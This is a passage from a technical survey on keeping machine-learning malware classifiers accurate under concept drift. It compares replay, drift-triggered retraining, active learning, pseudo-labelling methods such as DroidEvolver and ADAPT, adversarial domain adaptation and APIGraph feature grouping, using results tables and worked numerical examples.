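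Sliding and expanding windows have both worked in tests on the following month's files. *Is It Overkill?* used a three-month sliding window and maintained a high F1 for years, and Kan and colleagues used an expanding window. The two studies used different datasets and models, so their results don't show which window is better.

The maintainer can train a new model from scratch (a cold start) or continue training the old one (a warm start). Chen, Ding and Wagner found that warm starts worked better for neural networks when new labels were scarce, and they suspect this is because a warm start puts more emphasis on the newest samples. Their first training set had 30,533 apps from 2012. At 50 labels a month, a year of labelling added 600 apps, about 2% of the total, so a network trained from scratch would learn almost entirely from the old apps.

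### Forgetting and replay

Continuing to train the old model on new files alone risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned from earlier data. It may then miss old malware or flag old goodware. Rahman and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit this by reusing old malware, perhaps with slight changes.

EMBER's 2018 data showed a lot of turnover among malware families. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared again in February, alongside 425 new ones. But Emotet was among the ten most common families in 11 of the 12 months, so a model that forgot it would have made errors all year.

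Replay counters forgetting by mixing some stored files into each round of training. These files already have labels, so replay needs no extra work from analysts. The simplest version picks them at random. Rahman and colleagues' method, MADAR, tries to preserve the variety within each family, because they found that many families form several separate groups in the feature space. It works in three steps:

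1. It divides the budget between malware and goodware, in equal parts for EMBER and 1 to 9 for Android apps.
2. It divides the malware budget among families, either equally or in proportion to their size.
3. It fills half of each family's share with typical samples and half with outliers. To find the outliers, it uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that exploits the fact that unusual files are easy to separate from the rest.

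With a budget of 1,000 EMBER files, MADAR would select 500 malware files. Under the proportional version, a family that makes up a tenth of the stored malware would contribute 50 of these, 25 typical samples and 25 outliers. MADAR selects the goodware at random.

Rahman and colleagues tested replay on EMBER's Windows files, with monthly updates through 2018, and on 758,446 Android apps, with yearly updates from 2008 to 2016. The table gives average accuracy, and its MADAR figures are for the proportional version.

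| Stored files replayed | Windows, random | Windows, MADAR | Android, random | Android, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 400,000 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| All of them | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Replay clearly helps. On Android, training on new data alone gave an error rate of 5.6%, and replaying 50,000 stored apps reduced it to 3.1%, close to the 2.7% from training on everything. Random replay did as well as MADAR at that budget, although Rahman and colleagues present the result as a success for MADAR. Careful selection had a small advantage at 1,000 and 10,000 files and almost none above that. Two replay methods designed for image recognition did much worse than no replay, with an accuracy of about 70% on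 the Windows files at most budgets.

MADAR shortens training by replaying only some earlier files each round, but it doesn't reduce storage because it picks them from a pool of all earlier files.

The accuracy figures measure how well a model retains old malware more than how well it handles new malware. After each update, Rahman and colleagues tested the model on held-out files from the current period and every earlier one, then averaged the results. January's test files were used in all 12 rounds and December's in only one, so January contributes about 26% of the final Windows score and December 0.7%. No test used files from the month after an update. A model retrained on a sliding window would score poorly on this measure even if it classified next month's files very well, while a test on only next month's files could miss forgetting of older malware. Which result matters more depends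 on how much old malware users still encounter.

### Retraining only when a detector signals drift

Monthly retraining may waste effort in months with little drift and come too late in months with a lot. The alternative is to retrain when a drift detector signals a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with no retraining and with retraining at every opportunity, using 400 experiments.

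The researchers used the five largest families in KronoDroid, a collection of Android malware, for a total of 23,190 samples dated from 2005 to 2020. In each experiment, they trained a classifier to tell one family from another. They sorted the first family by date and split it into batches of 50, using 30 samples from each batch for training and 20 for testing. For the second family, they used the same 30 training and 20 test samples every time.

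Five families make 20 ordered pairs. With four types of classifier, that gives 80 experiments without retraining, 80 with retraining on every batch, and 80 for each of three detectors that don't need labels. The detectors were a one-class support vector machine, which counts outliers; mini-batch k-means, which measures how well clusters separate; and maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

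The neural network was the most accurate classifier when retrained on every batch. These are its averages over the 20 pairs, with each detector set midway between its most accurate and most economical settings.

| Schedule | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | 65% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 94.8% | 58% |
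| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | 69% |

For a family with 101 batches, the one-class detector would trigger about 35 retrainings instead of 100, but accuracy would be nearly two percentage points lower. It was also the fastest of the three to run, because it needs refitting only after it signals drift.

These savings don't yet show that the detectors trigger retraining at good times. Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not test retraining on a fixed schedule of every third batch, which would save about 67% of the work without a detector. If that schedule were equally accurate, the detectors would have provided no benefit over it.

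The accuracy figures are also hard to apply to real use. The experiments contained no goodware, so they don't measure false alarms, and the features included system calls recorded while the apps ran. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound on performance. They also used test accuracy to choose the detector settings. Half of every test consisted of the same 20 samples, which hides some of the decay. If the unretrained network classified all of those correctly, its 82.5% accuracy means it recognised only 65% of the drifting family.

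A trigger also leaves the maintainer with many samples to label. Each retraining used labels for 30 of the 50 samples in a batch, so even with 65% fewer retrainings, the maintainer would label about 21% of the drifting family. Other methods need far fewer labels because they choose which files to label.

### Active learning on a budget of 50 labels

In active learning, the maintainer chooses a small number of new samples for analysts to label, then retrains the classifier on them. The most common selection method, uncertainty sampling, picks the files whose scores are closest to the classifier's threshold. Labels for these files are more likely to change the classifier than labels for files it already classifies with confidence.

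Suppose 4,000 new files arrive in a month, 400 of them malicious, and analysts can label only 50 of them. The classifier misses 80 malicious files and wrongly flags 36 benign ones. Of the files it is most uncertain about, 30% are missed malware and 12% are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but their scale matches the data in Chen, Ding and Wagner's main experiment.

| | All new files | 50 chosen at random (average) | 50 most uncertain |
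|---|---|---|---|
| Missed malware | 80 | 1 | 15 |
| Detected malware | 320 | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 36 | 0.45 | 6 |
| Goodware classified correctly | 3,564 | 44.55 | 19 |

Labelling 50 randomly chosen files uses nearly 45 of the labels on goodware that the classifier already handles well and finds about one malicious file that it missed. Uncertainty sampling finds 15 missed malicious files with the same number of labels.

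Random sampling still has some advantages. Suppose 20 of the missed files look so much like goodware that the classifier is confident they are benign. Uncertainty sampling will never pick them, while random sampling finds one about every four months. Uncertainty sampling can also pick only near-copies of one program, because they all get almost the same score. A maintainer also can't estimate the overall error rate, which is 2.9% here, from the 21 errors among the 50 most uncertain files. Measuring decay requires labels for some randomly chosen files as well, and many more than 50 for a precise estimate.

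### Uncertainty sampling in TESSERACT

Pendlebury and colleagues, and later Kan and colleagues, tested uncertainty sampling at several budgets. They trained on apps from 2014 and retrained every month. The table gives the AUT for F1.

| Share of apps labelled | Drebin, 2015–2016 | MaMaDroid, 2015–2016 | Drebin, 2015–2018 | DeepDrebin, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
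| 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first few labels help most. In the four-year test, labelling 1% of the samples, about 42 a month, gave both classifiers nearly half the improvement that came from labelling all of them. Going from 1% to 25% took 48,000 more labels and raised Drebin's AUT by 0.13, about as much as the first 2,000 labels had.

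Labelling also compares well with rejecting doubtful verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues raised Drebin's two-year AUT to 0.72 by rejecting 10,283 verdicts and to 0.71 by labelling 709 apps. Someone would still have to examine the rejected apps.

These tests don't include a comparison with random choice, so they show that a few labels help but not that uncertainty is the right way to pick them. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments on BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, labelling randomly chosen samples worked about as well as more complex selection methods.

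Saul and colleagues therefore chose files to label at random in their own test on BODMAS. They retrained a decision-tree model each month with 1% of the previous month's files. Average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and the false positive rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%.

Labelling random files may work so well because much malware belongs to large families. If a new family makes up 5% of a month's 6,600 files, a random sample of 66 will include about three of its members, which may be enough for the model to recognise many of the rest. In the budget example, uncertainty sampling found 15 times as many missed files, but if those were near-copies of each other, the model would learn little more from them than from one.

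### The hierarchical contrastive classifier

Chen, Ding and Wagner set out to improve both the classifier and the selection of files. They started from a weakness in CADE's contrastive training, which pushes malware families as far from each other as from goodware. As a result, a new family can end up among the goodware. They showed this with an encoder trained on goodware and two malware families, Airpush and Fakeinst, which placed about half the samples of a third family, Admogo, in or near the benign region.

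The hierarchical version has two levels of similarity. Samples from the same malware family should be very close together, malware from different families should be fairly close, and malware and goodware should be far apart. After training on the same two families, the new encoder placed Admogo with the other malware.

The model consists of an encoder, which turns a file's features into a short vector, and a classifier that labels the vector. Chen, Ding and Wagner train both parts together by minimising

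L = L_hc + λ L_ce

Here L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and λ balances the two terms. L_hc is the contrastive loss. For each file in a batch, it adds three averages, where d is the distance between the file's vector and another file's, and m is a fixed margin:

- max(0, d − m), over files of the same class, except malware from the same family
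- d, over malware from the same family
- max(0, 2m − d), over files of the opposite class

The first term penalises a pair only if its distance exceeds m. The second penalises any nonzero distance, and the third penalises pairs of malware and goodware that are closer than 2m.

#### Choosing files by pseudo-loss

The method chooses which new files to label by calculating what Chen, Ding and Wagner call a pseudo-loss for each one. This is the training loss with two changes: the model's own verdict replaces the true label, and the family term is left out because the new file's family is unknown. The calculation compares each file with its nearest neighbours in the training set, whose labels are known. Analysts label the files with the highest pseudo-loss, and only the analysts' labels enter the training set.

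Suppose m = 1 and the model labels a new file benign. Its four nearest neighbours are two benign files at distances 0.9 and 1.2 and two malicious ones at 1.0 and 1.4. The benign pair contributes (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 and the malicious pair contributes (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, so the contrastive part of the score is 0.9. The contrastive part is 0 for a file that the model labels malicious and whose neighbours are all malicious and at distance 0.3. The first file lies between the two classes, so labelling it is a much better use of an analyst's time. The full score also adds λ times the classification loss, which on its own ranks files exactly as ordinary uncertainty does.

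Like ordinary uncertainty, this score misses confident mistakes, such as a malicious file that the encoder places deep among the goodware.

#### Labels and error rates

Chen, Ding and Wagner tested the method on API Graph (test months from July 2013 to December 2018) and on newer AndroZoo apps (July 2020 to December 2021). Both datasets were about 10% malware. The table shows how much malware was missed by their classifier and by a linear support vector machine with uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best of the older methods.

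| Labels per month | API Graph, linear | API Graph, contrastive | AndroZoo, linear | AndroZoo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The contrastive classifier wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 0.6% of goodware, depending on the dataset and budget. The older method's rate was also below 1%.

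The method improves results greatly on AndroZoo, where it missed less malware with 50 labels than the linear model did with 400. The best-known claim is that it cuts labelling effort by a factor of eight on API Graph, where it reaches an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month while the older methods need 400. That factor depends heavily on the target F1. The linear model had an F1 of 87.7% with 50 labels and 89.0% with 400, so a slightly lower target would have removed most of the difference.

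Some of the contrastive classifier's advantage may also come from its warm start in the main comparison. The older methods all used cold starts, although Chen, Ding and Wagner had found that warm starts work better for neural networks. The contrastive classifier also requires more work per label, since analysts must name each malicious file's family.

The same experiments tested CADE's drift score as a way to choose which files to label. With 50 labels a month on API Graph, a linear model trained on files chosen by this score missed 36.1% of malware and flagged 12.9% of goodware. With uncertainty sampling, those rates were 16.9% and 0.6%. Choosing files that look unlike the training data therefore worked poorly when few could be labelled.

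#### Later evaluations

The method's steady performance on API Graph may be partly due to the dataset, on which even a model that was never retrained got only slightly worse after an initial drop. On newer apps, F1 fell for every method that Herzog and colleagues updated monthly, and Chen, Ding and Wagner's own classifier missed more than a fifth of malware at every budget.

Leakage between training and test data can also inflate a classifier's score. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) takes the retraining method as its first case study. Leakage occurs when test files duplicate or nearly duplicate training files, so a high score partly reflects files the model has effectively trained on. Such copies also arrive in real use and are worth catching, but catching them is weak evidence that a classifier can cope with new malware.

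By 2026, Wagner was also working on a way to avoid monthly labels. He co-authored *Trident*, which combines a static classifier with detection rules that a language model writes from records of what files do when they run. Without retraining, it reached an average F1 of 0.982 on BODMAS, compared with 0.978 for the static model that Saul and colleagues retrained every month. However, it has to run every file in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more.

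## Updating with few or no new labels

Even 50 new labels a month require an analyst, and antivirus verdicts can take a year to settle. One way to update a classifier in the meantime is to train it on pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions used as if they were true labels. Another is to combine a few new labels with many old ones, while training the model to ignore whatever distinguishes old files from new. Pseudo-labels take almost no work to produce, but a classifier that trains on its own mistakes can end up worse than one left unchanged.

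### DroidEvolver

In online learning, a model changes a little after every file instead of waiting for a month's batch. For a linear model like Drebin's, the simplest update is

w ← w + η y x

where w holds the weights, x is the file's feature vector, y is +1 for malware and −1 for goodware, and η is a small step size. The update raises the weight of every feature in a malicious file and lowers the weight of every feature in a benign one.

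DroidEvolver, which Xu, Li and colleagues published in 2019, applies online learning to Android apps without any labels after the initial training. Chen and colleagues describe how it works. For each new app, it goes through these steps:

1. Five linear models, each with its own online learning algorithm, score the app. A weighted sum of their scores gives the verdict.
2. DroidEvolver compares the app with a buffer of apps that represent the current data. If the app looks unusual to one of the models, that model counts as ageing.
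3. The models that are not ageing vote on the app, and the result is its pseudo-label.
4. The ageing models train on the app with that pseudo-label. They also add any features they have not met before, which is DroidEvolver's answer to feature-space drift.

Suppose the five scores are −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.5, with equal weights. Their sum is −0.9, so the models would label the app benign. If the test flags the first two models as ageing, the other three scores add up to +0.6, so the first two models train on the app as malware. This is an improvement if the app is malware. But if the test had flagged the last two models instead, two correct models would have trained on the wrong label. This is a real danger, because Barbero and colleagues found that DroidEvolver's comparison with its buffer rejected more correct verdicts than it kept.

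### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

The earlier three-feature classifier had weights of +2 for sending text messages and +1 for reading contacts, and a constant of −1.5. It missed the variant with the unfamiliar library because it gave that variant a score of −0.5.

Suppose the classifier trains on its own predicted label, with a step size of 0.2 and the constant unchanged. The weight for contacts falls to 0.8, and the library gets a weight of −0.2. The next copy of the variant scores 0.8 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the classifier makes the same mistake with more confidence. The table continues the run and compares it with training on the true label.

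| Copies of the variant used in training | Variant, pseudo-labels | Old malware, pseudo-labels | Variant, true labels | Old malware, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | −0.9 | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.7 |
| 2 | −1.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| 4 | −2.1 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| 8 | −3.7 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +3.1 |

The classifier catches the variant after training on two copies with true labels, but never catches it when trained with pseudo-labels. After eight pseudo-labeled copies, it also misses the old malware, because both versions read contacts. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it doesn't require an attacker.

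The run is harsher than most real ones because it leaves out all other apps and keeps updating even when a score is already far from the threshold, where many online algorithms would skip the update. With a cut-off at −1, training would have stopped after two copies and the old malware would have stayed detectable, though the variant would still go undetected. Voting among five models helps only if they make different mistakes, and five linear models trained on the same apps may well make the same ones.

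### What happened when others tested DroidEvolver

About half the apps in the original DroidEvolver data were malware (34,722 malicious and 33,294 benign), according to *ActDroid* (2024). Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined the system in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021). Its performance dropped suddenly and severely once the data had a realistic share of malware, according to Alam and colleagues.

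A likely reason is that a larger share of the malware pseudo-labels are wrong when malware is rare. If a model catches 70% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of goodware, 7% of its malware pseudo-labels are wrong when half of the apps are malicious, but 39% are wrong when only a tenth are.

Kan and colleagues also released a repaired version, DroidEvolver++. It changes how the system generates pseudo-labels, to reduce self-poisoning, and also how the models vote and how the buffer is updated. The repairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Alam and colleagues report that when the system had only pseudo-labels, its performance still deteriorated rapidly after a short time.

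In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels for updating DroidEvolver. They trained the original DroidEvolver on the first three months of 2015, then ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen apps a month until the end of 2016. They used Drebin's features because they did not have the original data. F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with pseudo-labels and above 0.8 with true labels. The gap appeared in the first test month, which Chen and colleagues take as confirmation of self-poisoning. The results show that pseudo-labels are much worse than true ones, but the comparison did not include a frozen copy of DroidEvolver, so it can't show whether updating on pseudo-labels was worse than not updating at all.

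DroidEvolver's gain from adding new features almost disappeared when it trained on true labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that feature updates may help when labels are noisy. This may be because a model without true labels can learn a new feature only from malware it already recognises. If some variants use both an old message-sending call and a new library, the model can label them correctly, give the library a positive weight and later catch variants that use the library alone. Chen and colleagues also found that new features made little difference in DroidEvolver++, but they tested it only with true labels, so the result doesn't show how well its new pseudo-labels work.

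*MORPH* (2024) reports that analyst labels can offset self-poisoning, and that pseudo-labels can reduce how often a model needs analyst labels. Its method uses neural networks instead of linear models. Alam and colleagues criticise it for a high false positive rate.

### ADAPT

Alam and colleagues' method, ADAPT (2025), retrains the model monthly and keeps the original, correctly labelled training files. Keeping these files limits how far a run of wrong pseudo-labels can skew the model. ADAPT works with random forests, neural networks and XGBoost, a decision-tree method.

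ADAPT accepts a pseudo-label only if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and it sets separate thresholds for malware and goodware. Each one moves with the model's confidence:

new threshold = λ × (mean probability for that class) + (1 − λ) × (base threshold)

The mean probability for each class is calculated over the month's files that the model assigns to that class. For XGBoost on API Graph, tuning gave base thresholds of 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for goodware. If λ is 0.5 and the mean probabilities are 0.80 and 0.99, the thresholds become 0.75 and 0.98. A file that the model classifies as malware with a probability of 0.78 is then added to the training set as malware, while a file that it classifies as benign with a probability of 0.97 is left out.

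The thresholds differ because the two classes drift differently. Malware changes faster, so models are less confident about it, and a strict threshold would exclude the new malware they most need to learn. Malware authors also have a reason to imitate goodware, while benign developers gain nothing by imitating malware. A lenient threshold for goodware would therefore let evasive malware into the training set labeled as benign, as happened in the numerical run.

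ADAPT's malware threshold falls when the model becomes less confident, which is a drawback because the model's labels are least reliable then. On API Graph, ADAPT mislabelled goodware as malware much more often than the reverse, and these errors worsened after about four years.

ADAPT then enlarges the training set in two ways. It makes altered copies of files by replacing some feature values with values from other files of the same class, and after the initial training it keeps a copy only if the current model still gives it the original label. It also uses mixup, which blends pairs of files and their labels. A blend of 70% malware and 30% goodware gets a label of 0.7, which discourages the model from being overconfident. (Random forests can't use fractional labels, so they get the label of the larger part.)

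Alam and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured F1 over the first six test months of API Graph. Using the strict goodware threshold for both classes lowered the neural network's F1 from 85.2% to 81.2%, and removing mixup lowered it to 81.5%. XGBoost's F1 fell by about one point or less whichever part they removed.

#### Results on five datasets

The main tests covered two Android datasets, two Windows datasets and one PDF dataset. The table below gives average F1 over the test periods, and all columns except DroidEvolver++ are for XGBoost. The first Android dataset in the table contains apps from 2019 to 2021 with Drebin's features.

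| Dataset | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, newer apps | 44.9% | 34.7% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android, API Graph | 66.5% | 42.3% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Windows, BODMAS | 99.2% | 90.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows, EMBER | 92.3% | 76.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF | 97.9% | 60.8% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

DroidEvolver++ did worse than a frozen XGBoost model on every dataset, probably in part because it uses linear models and doesn't use the original training data. On API Graph it missed 66% of malware and rarely flagged goodware, but on EMBER it wrongly flagged 25% of goodware.

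ADAPT helped most where drift was worst, but on both Android datasets it remained more than ten points behind retraining with true labels. On the newer apps it still missed 57% of malware, compared with 66% for the frozen model. On API Graph it cut missed malware from 43% to 22%, but false alarms rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. If every month had been the same size, ADAPT would have caught about 2,850 more malicious apps and flagged about 2,260 more benign ones. On EMBER, ADAPT scored higher than retraining with true labels, but the true-label version did not use altered copies or mixup, so the result doesn't show that pseudo-labels were better than true ones.

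The gains depend on the model. ADAPT slightly lowered F1 for random forests on both Windows datasets and for the neural network on PDF files.

The tests also used more labels than the method's description suggests. On the newer Android apps, Alam and colleagues chose the thresholds and other settings using 11,326 labelled apps from the six months after the training period. A maintainer who had those labels could instead train on them. The EMBER test is cleaner because it reused the settings from BODMAS, and XGBoost gained 1.2 points on it.

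A few true labels help far more than many pseudo-labels. When Alam and colleagues gave XGBoost true labels for the 50 most uncertain apps each month, its F1 on the newer Android apps was 81.3%. Adding ADAPT raised this to 81.7%. XGBoost reached only 68.3% when retrained on all the true labels, so the two experiments must have differed in some important way. On API Graph, adding ADAPT to the 50 labels reduced the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6% but raised false alarms from 0.36% to 0.79%.

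Alam and colleagues based ADAPT on a theoretical result that bounds the error of self-training when data change gradually. If a malware family shifts a little each month, the model can label most of its new members correctly and learn to recognize the rest by training on those labels. A new family that resembles goodware from the day it appears doesn't give the model those initial correct labels.

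### Adversarial domain adaptation

A maintainer with a few new labels has to combine them with thousands of old ones. In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) use domain adaptation, which trains a model to form similar internal representations of old and new data. They are concerned that a classifier may rely on clues that soon disappear. For instance, some packed malware consists mostly of instructions that reserve space for data. A network trained on many such files may treat those instructions as a sign of malware, then miss later malware that has fewer of them.

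Li and colleagues disassemble each program and build its control-flow graph, a map of the blocks of instructions in a program and the jumps between them. They then use three neural networks. The generator turns the graph into a list of numbers, the classifier uses those numbers to label the file, and the discriminator uses them to predict whether the file is old or new. The method is called "adversarial" because the generator is trained to defeat the discriminator, and it involves no attacker.

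Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, named this method AdvDA. Their version has the same three networks but represents each file as an image, with a generator already trained on ordinary photographs. The two versions write the alignment term slightly differently. In the later one, the generator and classifier minimise

L(old) + λ₁ L(new) + λ₂ Ω

L(old) is the classification loss on the old labelled files, and L(new) is the same loss on the few new ones. Ω is the negative of the best discriminator's loss, summed over both periods. If the discriminator separates old files from new perfectly, its loss is 0 and so is Ω. If it does no better than chance, its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for each period and Ω is about −1.39. Minimising Ω therefore makes the two periods harder to distinguish, while minimising the two classification losses keeps the information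 that separates malware from goodware. Li, Akil and Bertino set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.02.

#### Results by number of new labels

To test on recent malware, Li and colleagues trained on files from March to May 2024, added randomly chosen labelled files from July, and tested on files from August. They then repeated this with labelled files from August and tested on September. The table gives the average F1. The warm start trains MCBG, an earlier classifier for control-flow graphs, on the old files and then on the new ones. The cold start trains MCBG on the new files alone.

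| New labels | Cold start | Warm start | Adversarial domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53.8% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 56.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 200 | 62.7% | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| 300 | 70.4% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 71.6% | 77.5% | 82.4% |

Domain adaptation led by two to five points at every label budget. On Big-15, an older collection of nine malware families, the lead nearly disappeared as the number of labels grew. Li and colleagues regrouped that malware into more distinct clusters and treated one cluster at a time as new. In that test, domain adaptation's average lead over the warm start was 8.9 points with 20 labels and 0.2 points with 500.

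The method also helped when existing families changed. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to name a file's family or label it benign, using a dataset of seven families split at points where they had evolved. With 10 new labels per class, accuracy was 83% with the method and 71% with the warm start. With 45 per class, accuracy was 91% and 89%.

Li and colleagues' method needed 200 labels to reach the accuracy that a warm start reached with 500, so it cut labelling effort by a factor of 2.5 compared with ordinary retraining. They report a factor of five, but that figure compares their method with earlier classifiers that were trained on three quarters of a month's malware and had no old data to learn from.

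It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from alignment. None of the baselines trains on old and new files together without an alignment term, and this joint training alone might provide much of the benefit. Another weakness is that the test contained no real drift in goodware. The goodware, which came from clean Windows installations and common applications, had no dates and was split between the periods at random.

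Accuracy with 20 labels can also overstate how useful a detector is. Li, Akil and Bertino used 500 new labels a month because with fewer, the detector needed a threshold close to 1 to keep the false positive rate low, and it rejected most files. Even with 500, AdvDA detected an average of about 70% of unaltered malware from August to December 2024, at false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The version based on control-flow graphs might do better, since Li and colleagues found that images were the weakest representation when labels were few. Li and Bertino also worked on adapting Windows detectors without new labels, in *LFreeDA* (2025).

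#### When alignment can hurt

Alignment assumes that the features old and new files share still indicate the same label. Suppose a group of files with identical features makes up the same share of the files in both periods, but 10% of the old ones are malicious and 60% of the new ones are. With λ₁ = 0.5, the weighted sum of the two classification losses is lowest when the model gives the group a malware probability of (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60) / 1.5 ≈ 0.27. The model therefore labels the whole group benign, although most of the new files in it are malicious.

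Without alignment, the model could get around this by using another feature that reveals a file's age, such as a library version. It could then learn that the group is suspicious only when the library is recent. The alignment term discourages this because the same feature would help the discriminator tell the periods apart. Real features do change in this way, as `googletagmanager.com` did when the Dnotua family arrived in Chow and colleagues' data. Li and colleagues did not test alignment on such a reversal.

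A change in the share of malware causes a separate problem. If the representations of old and new files match perfectly, the classifier must flag the same proportion of each. Suppose 10% of old files are malicious and the classifier flags exactly those. If malware rises to 40% of new files, the classifier still flags only 10% of them, so it misses at least three quarters of the new malware. In practice, alignment is never perfect, and training on the new labels tends to reduce this error. Li and colleagues' experiments on 2024 malware barely tested this problem, because malware made up about 38% of the old files and 44% of the new ones.

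## Choosing features that last

A classifier needs fewer repairs if its features keep their meaning for years. Two distinct properties help with this. A feature can stay informative, still separating malware from goodware long after training. It can also be hard for malware authors to drop without giving something up.

A feature can stay informative even if malware authors could easily change it. Revmob's two web addresses remained the family's most important features throughout Chow and colleagues' data, although an author can replace an address by editing one string. Features that are hard to remove can also become uninformative. Malware that makes money from premium-rate messages can't send them without the `SEND_SMS` permission, but if most malware authors moved to intrusive advertising, the permission would hardly separate malware from benign apps any more.

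Researchers can use files with known dates to estimate how long a feature has stayed informative. How hard the feature is for an attacker to change depends on what the malware is for, which a feature vector doesn't record. Most methods for finding durable features don't account for this difficulty.

### Grouping calls by meaning

New versions of malware often do the same thing by different means. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of XLoader, an Android banking trojan that went through six variants between April 2018 and late 2019. An early version sends the phone's identifier to a server over an ordinary web connection. Later versions use a plain network socket, and still later ones use an encrypted socket. A classifier with a separate feature for each API call treats these methods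 as unrelated, so what it learned about web connections doesn't help it detect the versions that use sockets.

Their system, APIGraph, gives calls with similar meanings a shared feature. It takes the meanings from Android's official documentation:

1. APIGraph extracts relations between methods, classes, packages and permissions, such as "this method throws that exception" or "this method requires that permission". The documentation for Android 10 yields 121,345 relations.
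2. It assigns a vector to every item and every type of relation. For each recorded relation r from item h to item t, training minimises ‖h + r − t‖². Two methods that both require internet permission therefore get similar vectors, because h₁ + r and h₂ + r both have to land near the same t.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the methods into 2,000 groups.
4. The classifier receives one feature per group instead of one per call.

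XLoader's three ways of connecting all require internet permission and throw the same exception, so the method groups them together. A classifier trained on the web version then receives the same feature from the socket versions. The method covers only documented Android API calls, so it leaves Drebin's permission and network address features unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues assembled a dataset of 322,594 apps, which later studies call API Graph. They added APIGraph to four classifiers. To get the AUT figures below, they trained on each year's apps, tested on the next year's, and averaged the results over six test years. For the label counts, they trained on apps from 2012 and then tested month by month. Whenever F1 fell below 0.8, they labelled the most uncertain apps, 1% at a time, until F1 reached 0.9.

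| Classifier | AUT, original | AUT, APIGraph | Labels, original | Labels, APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 0.63 | 0.75 | 22,411 | 14,999 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.73 | 0.88 | 20,767 | 12,913 |
| Drebin | 0.75 | 0.87 | 167,005 | 6,173 |
| Neural network, Drebin's features | 0.80 | 0.87 | 28,408 | 9,292 |

APIGraph's saving in labels ranges from 33% for MaMaDroid to 96% for Drebin. Drebin's saving is so large because the original version needed labels for more than half of the apps in the test years and still barely reached the target. In a separate experiment, the original version's AUT was only 0.80 with labels for half of each month's apps, while the version with APIGraph reached 0.86 with labels for 1%.

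That experiment also suggests that grouping API calls made these classifiers better in general, not just slower to age. If APIGraph's only benefit were resistance to drift, plenty of fresh labels should have closed most of the gap between the versions with and without it. But for Drebin, the gap only shrank from 0.17 with 1% of apps labelled to 0.11 with 50%, and for the neural network it didn't shrink at all.

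To test stability directly, Zhang and colleagues split each of 30 malware families into ten successive batches and compared the features in neighbouring batches. The feature sets were nearly identical when the features were groups, and overlapped much less when they were individual calls. But any coarse grouping would have some of this effect. Each group holds about 30 methods on average, so two batches can use entirely different calls and still activate the same groups. A comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much of the stability comes from grouping by meaning.

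The same team's journal version, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), extends the method to Windows. It reports that APIGraph slowed ageing by 5.9% to 19.6% across five detectors and nearly 340,000 samples.

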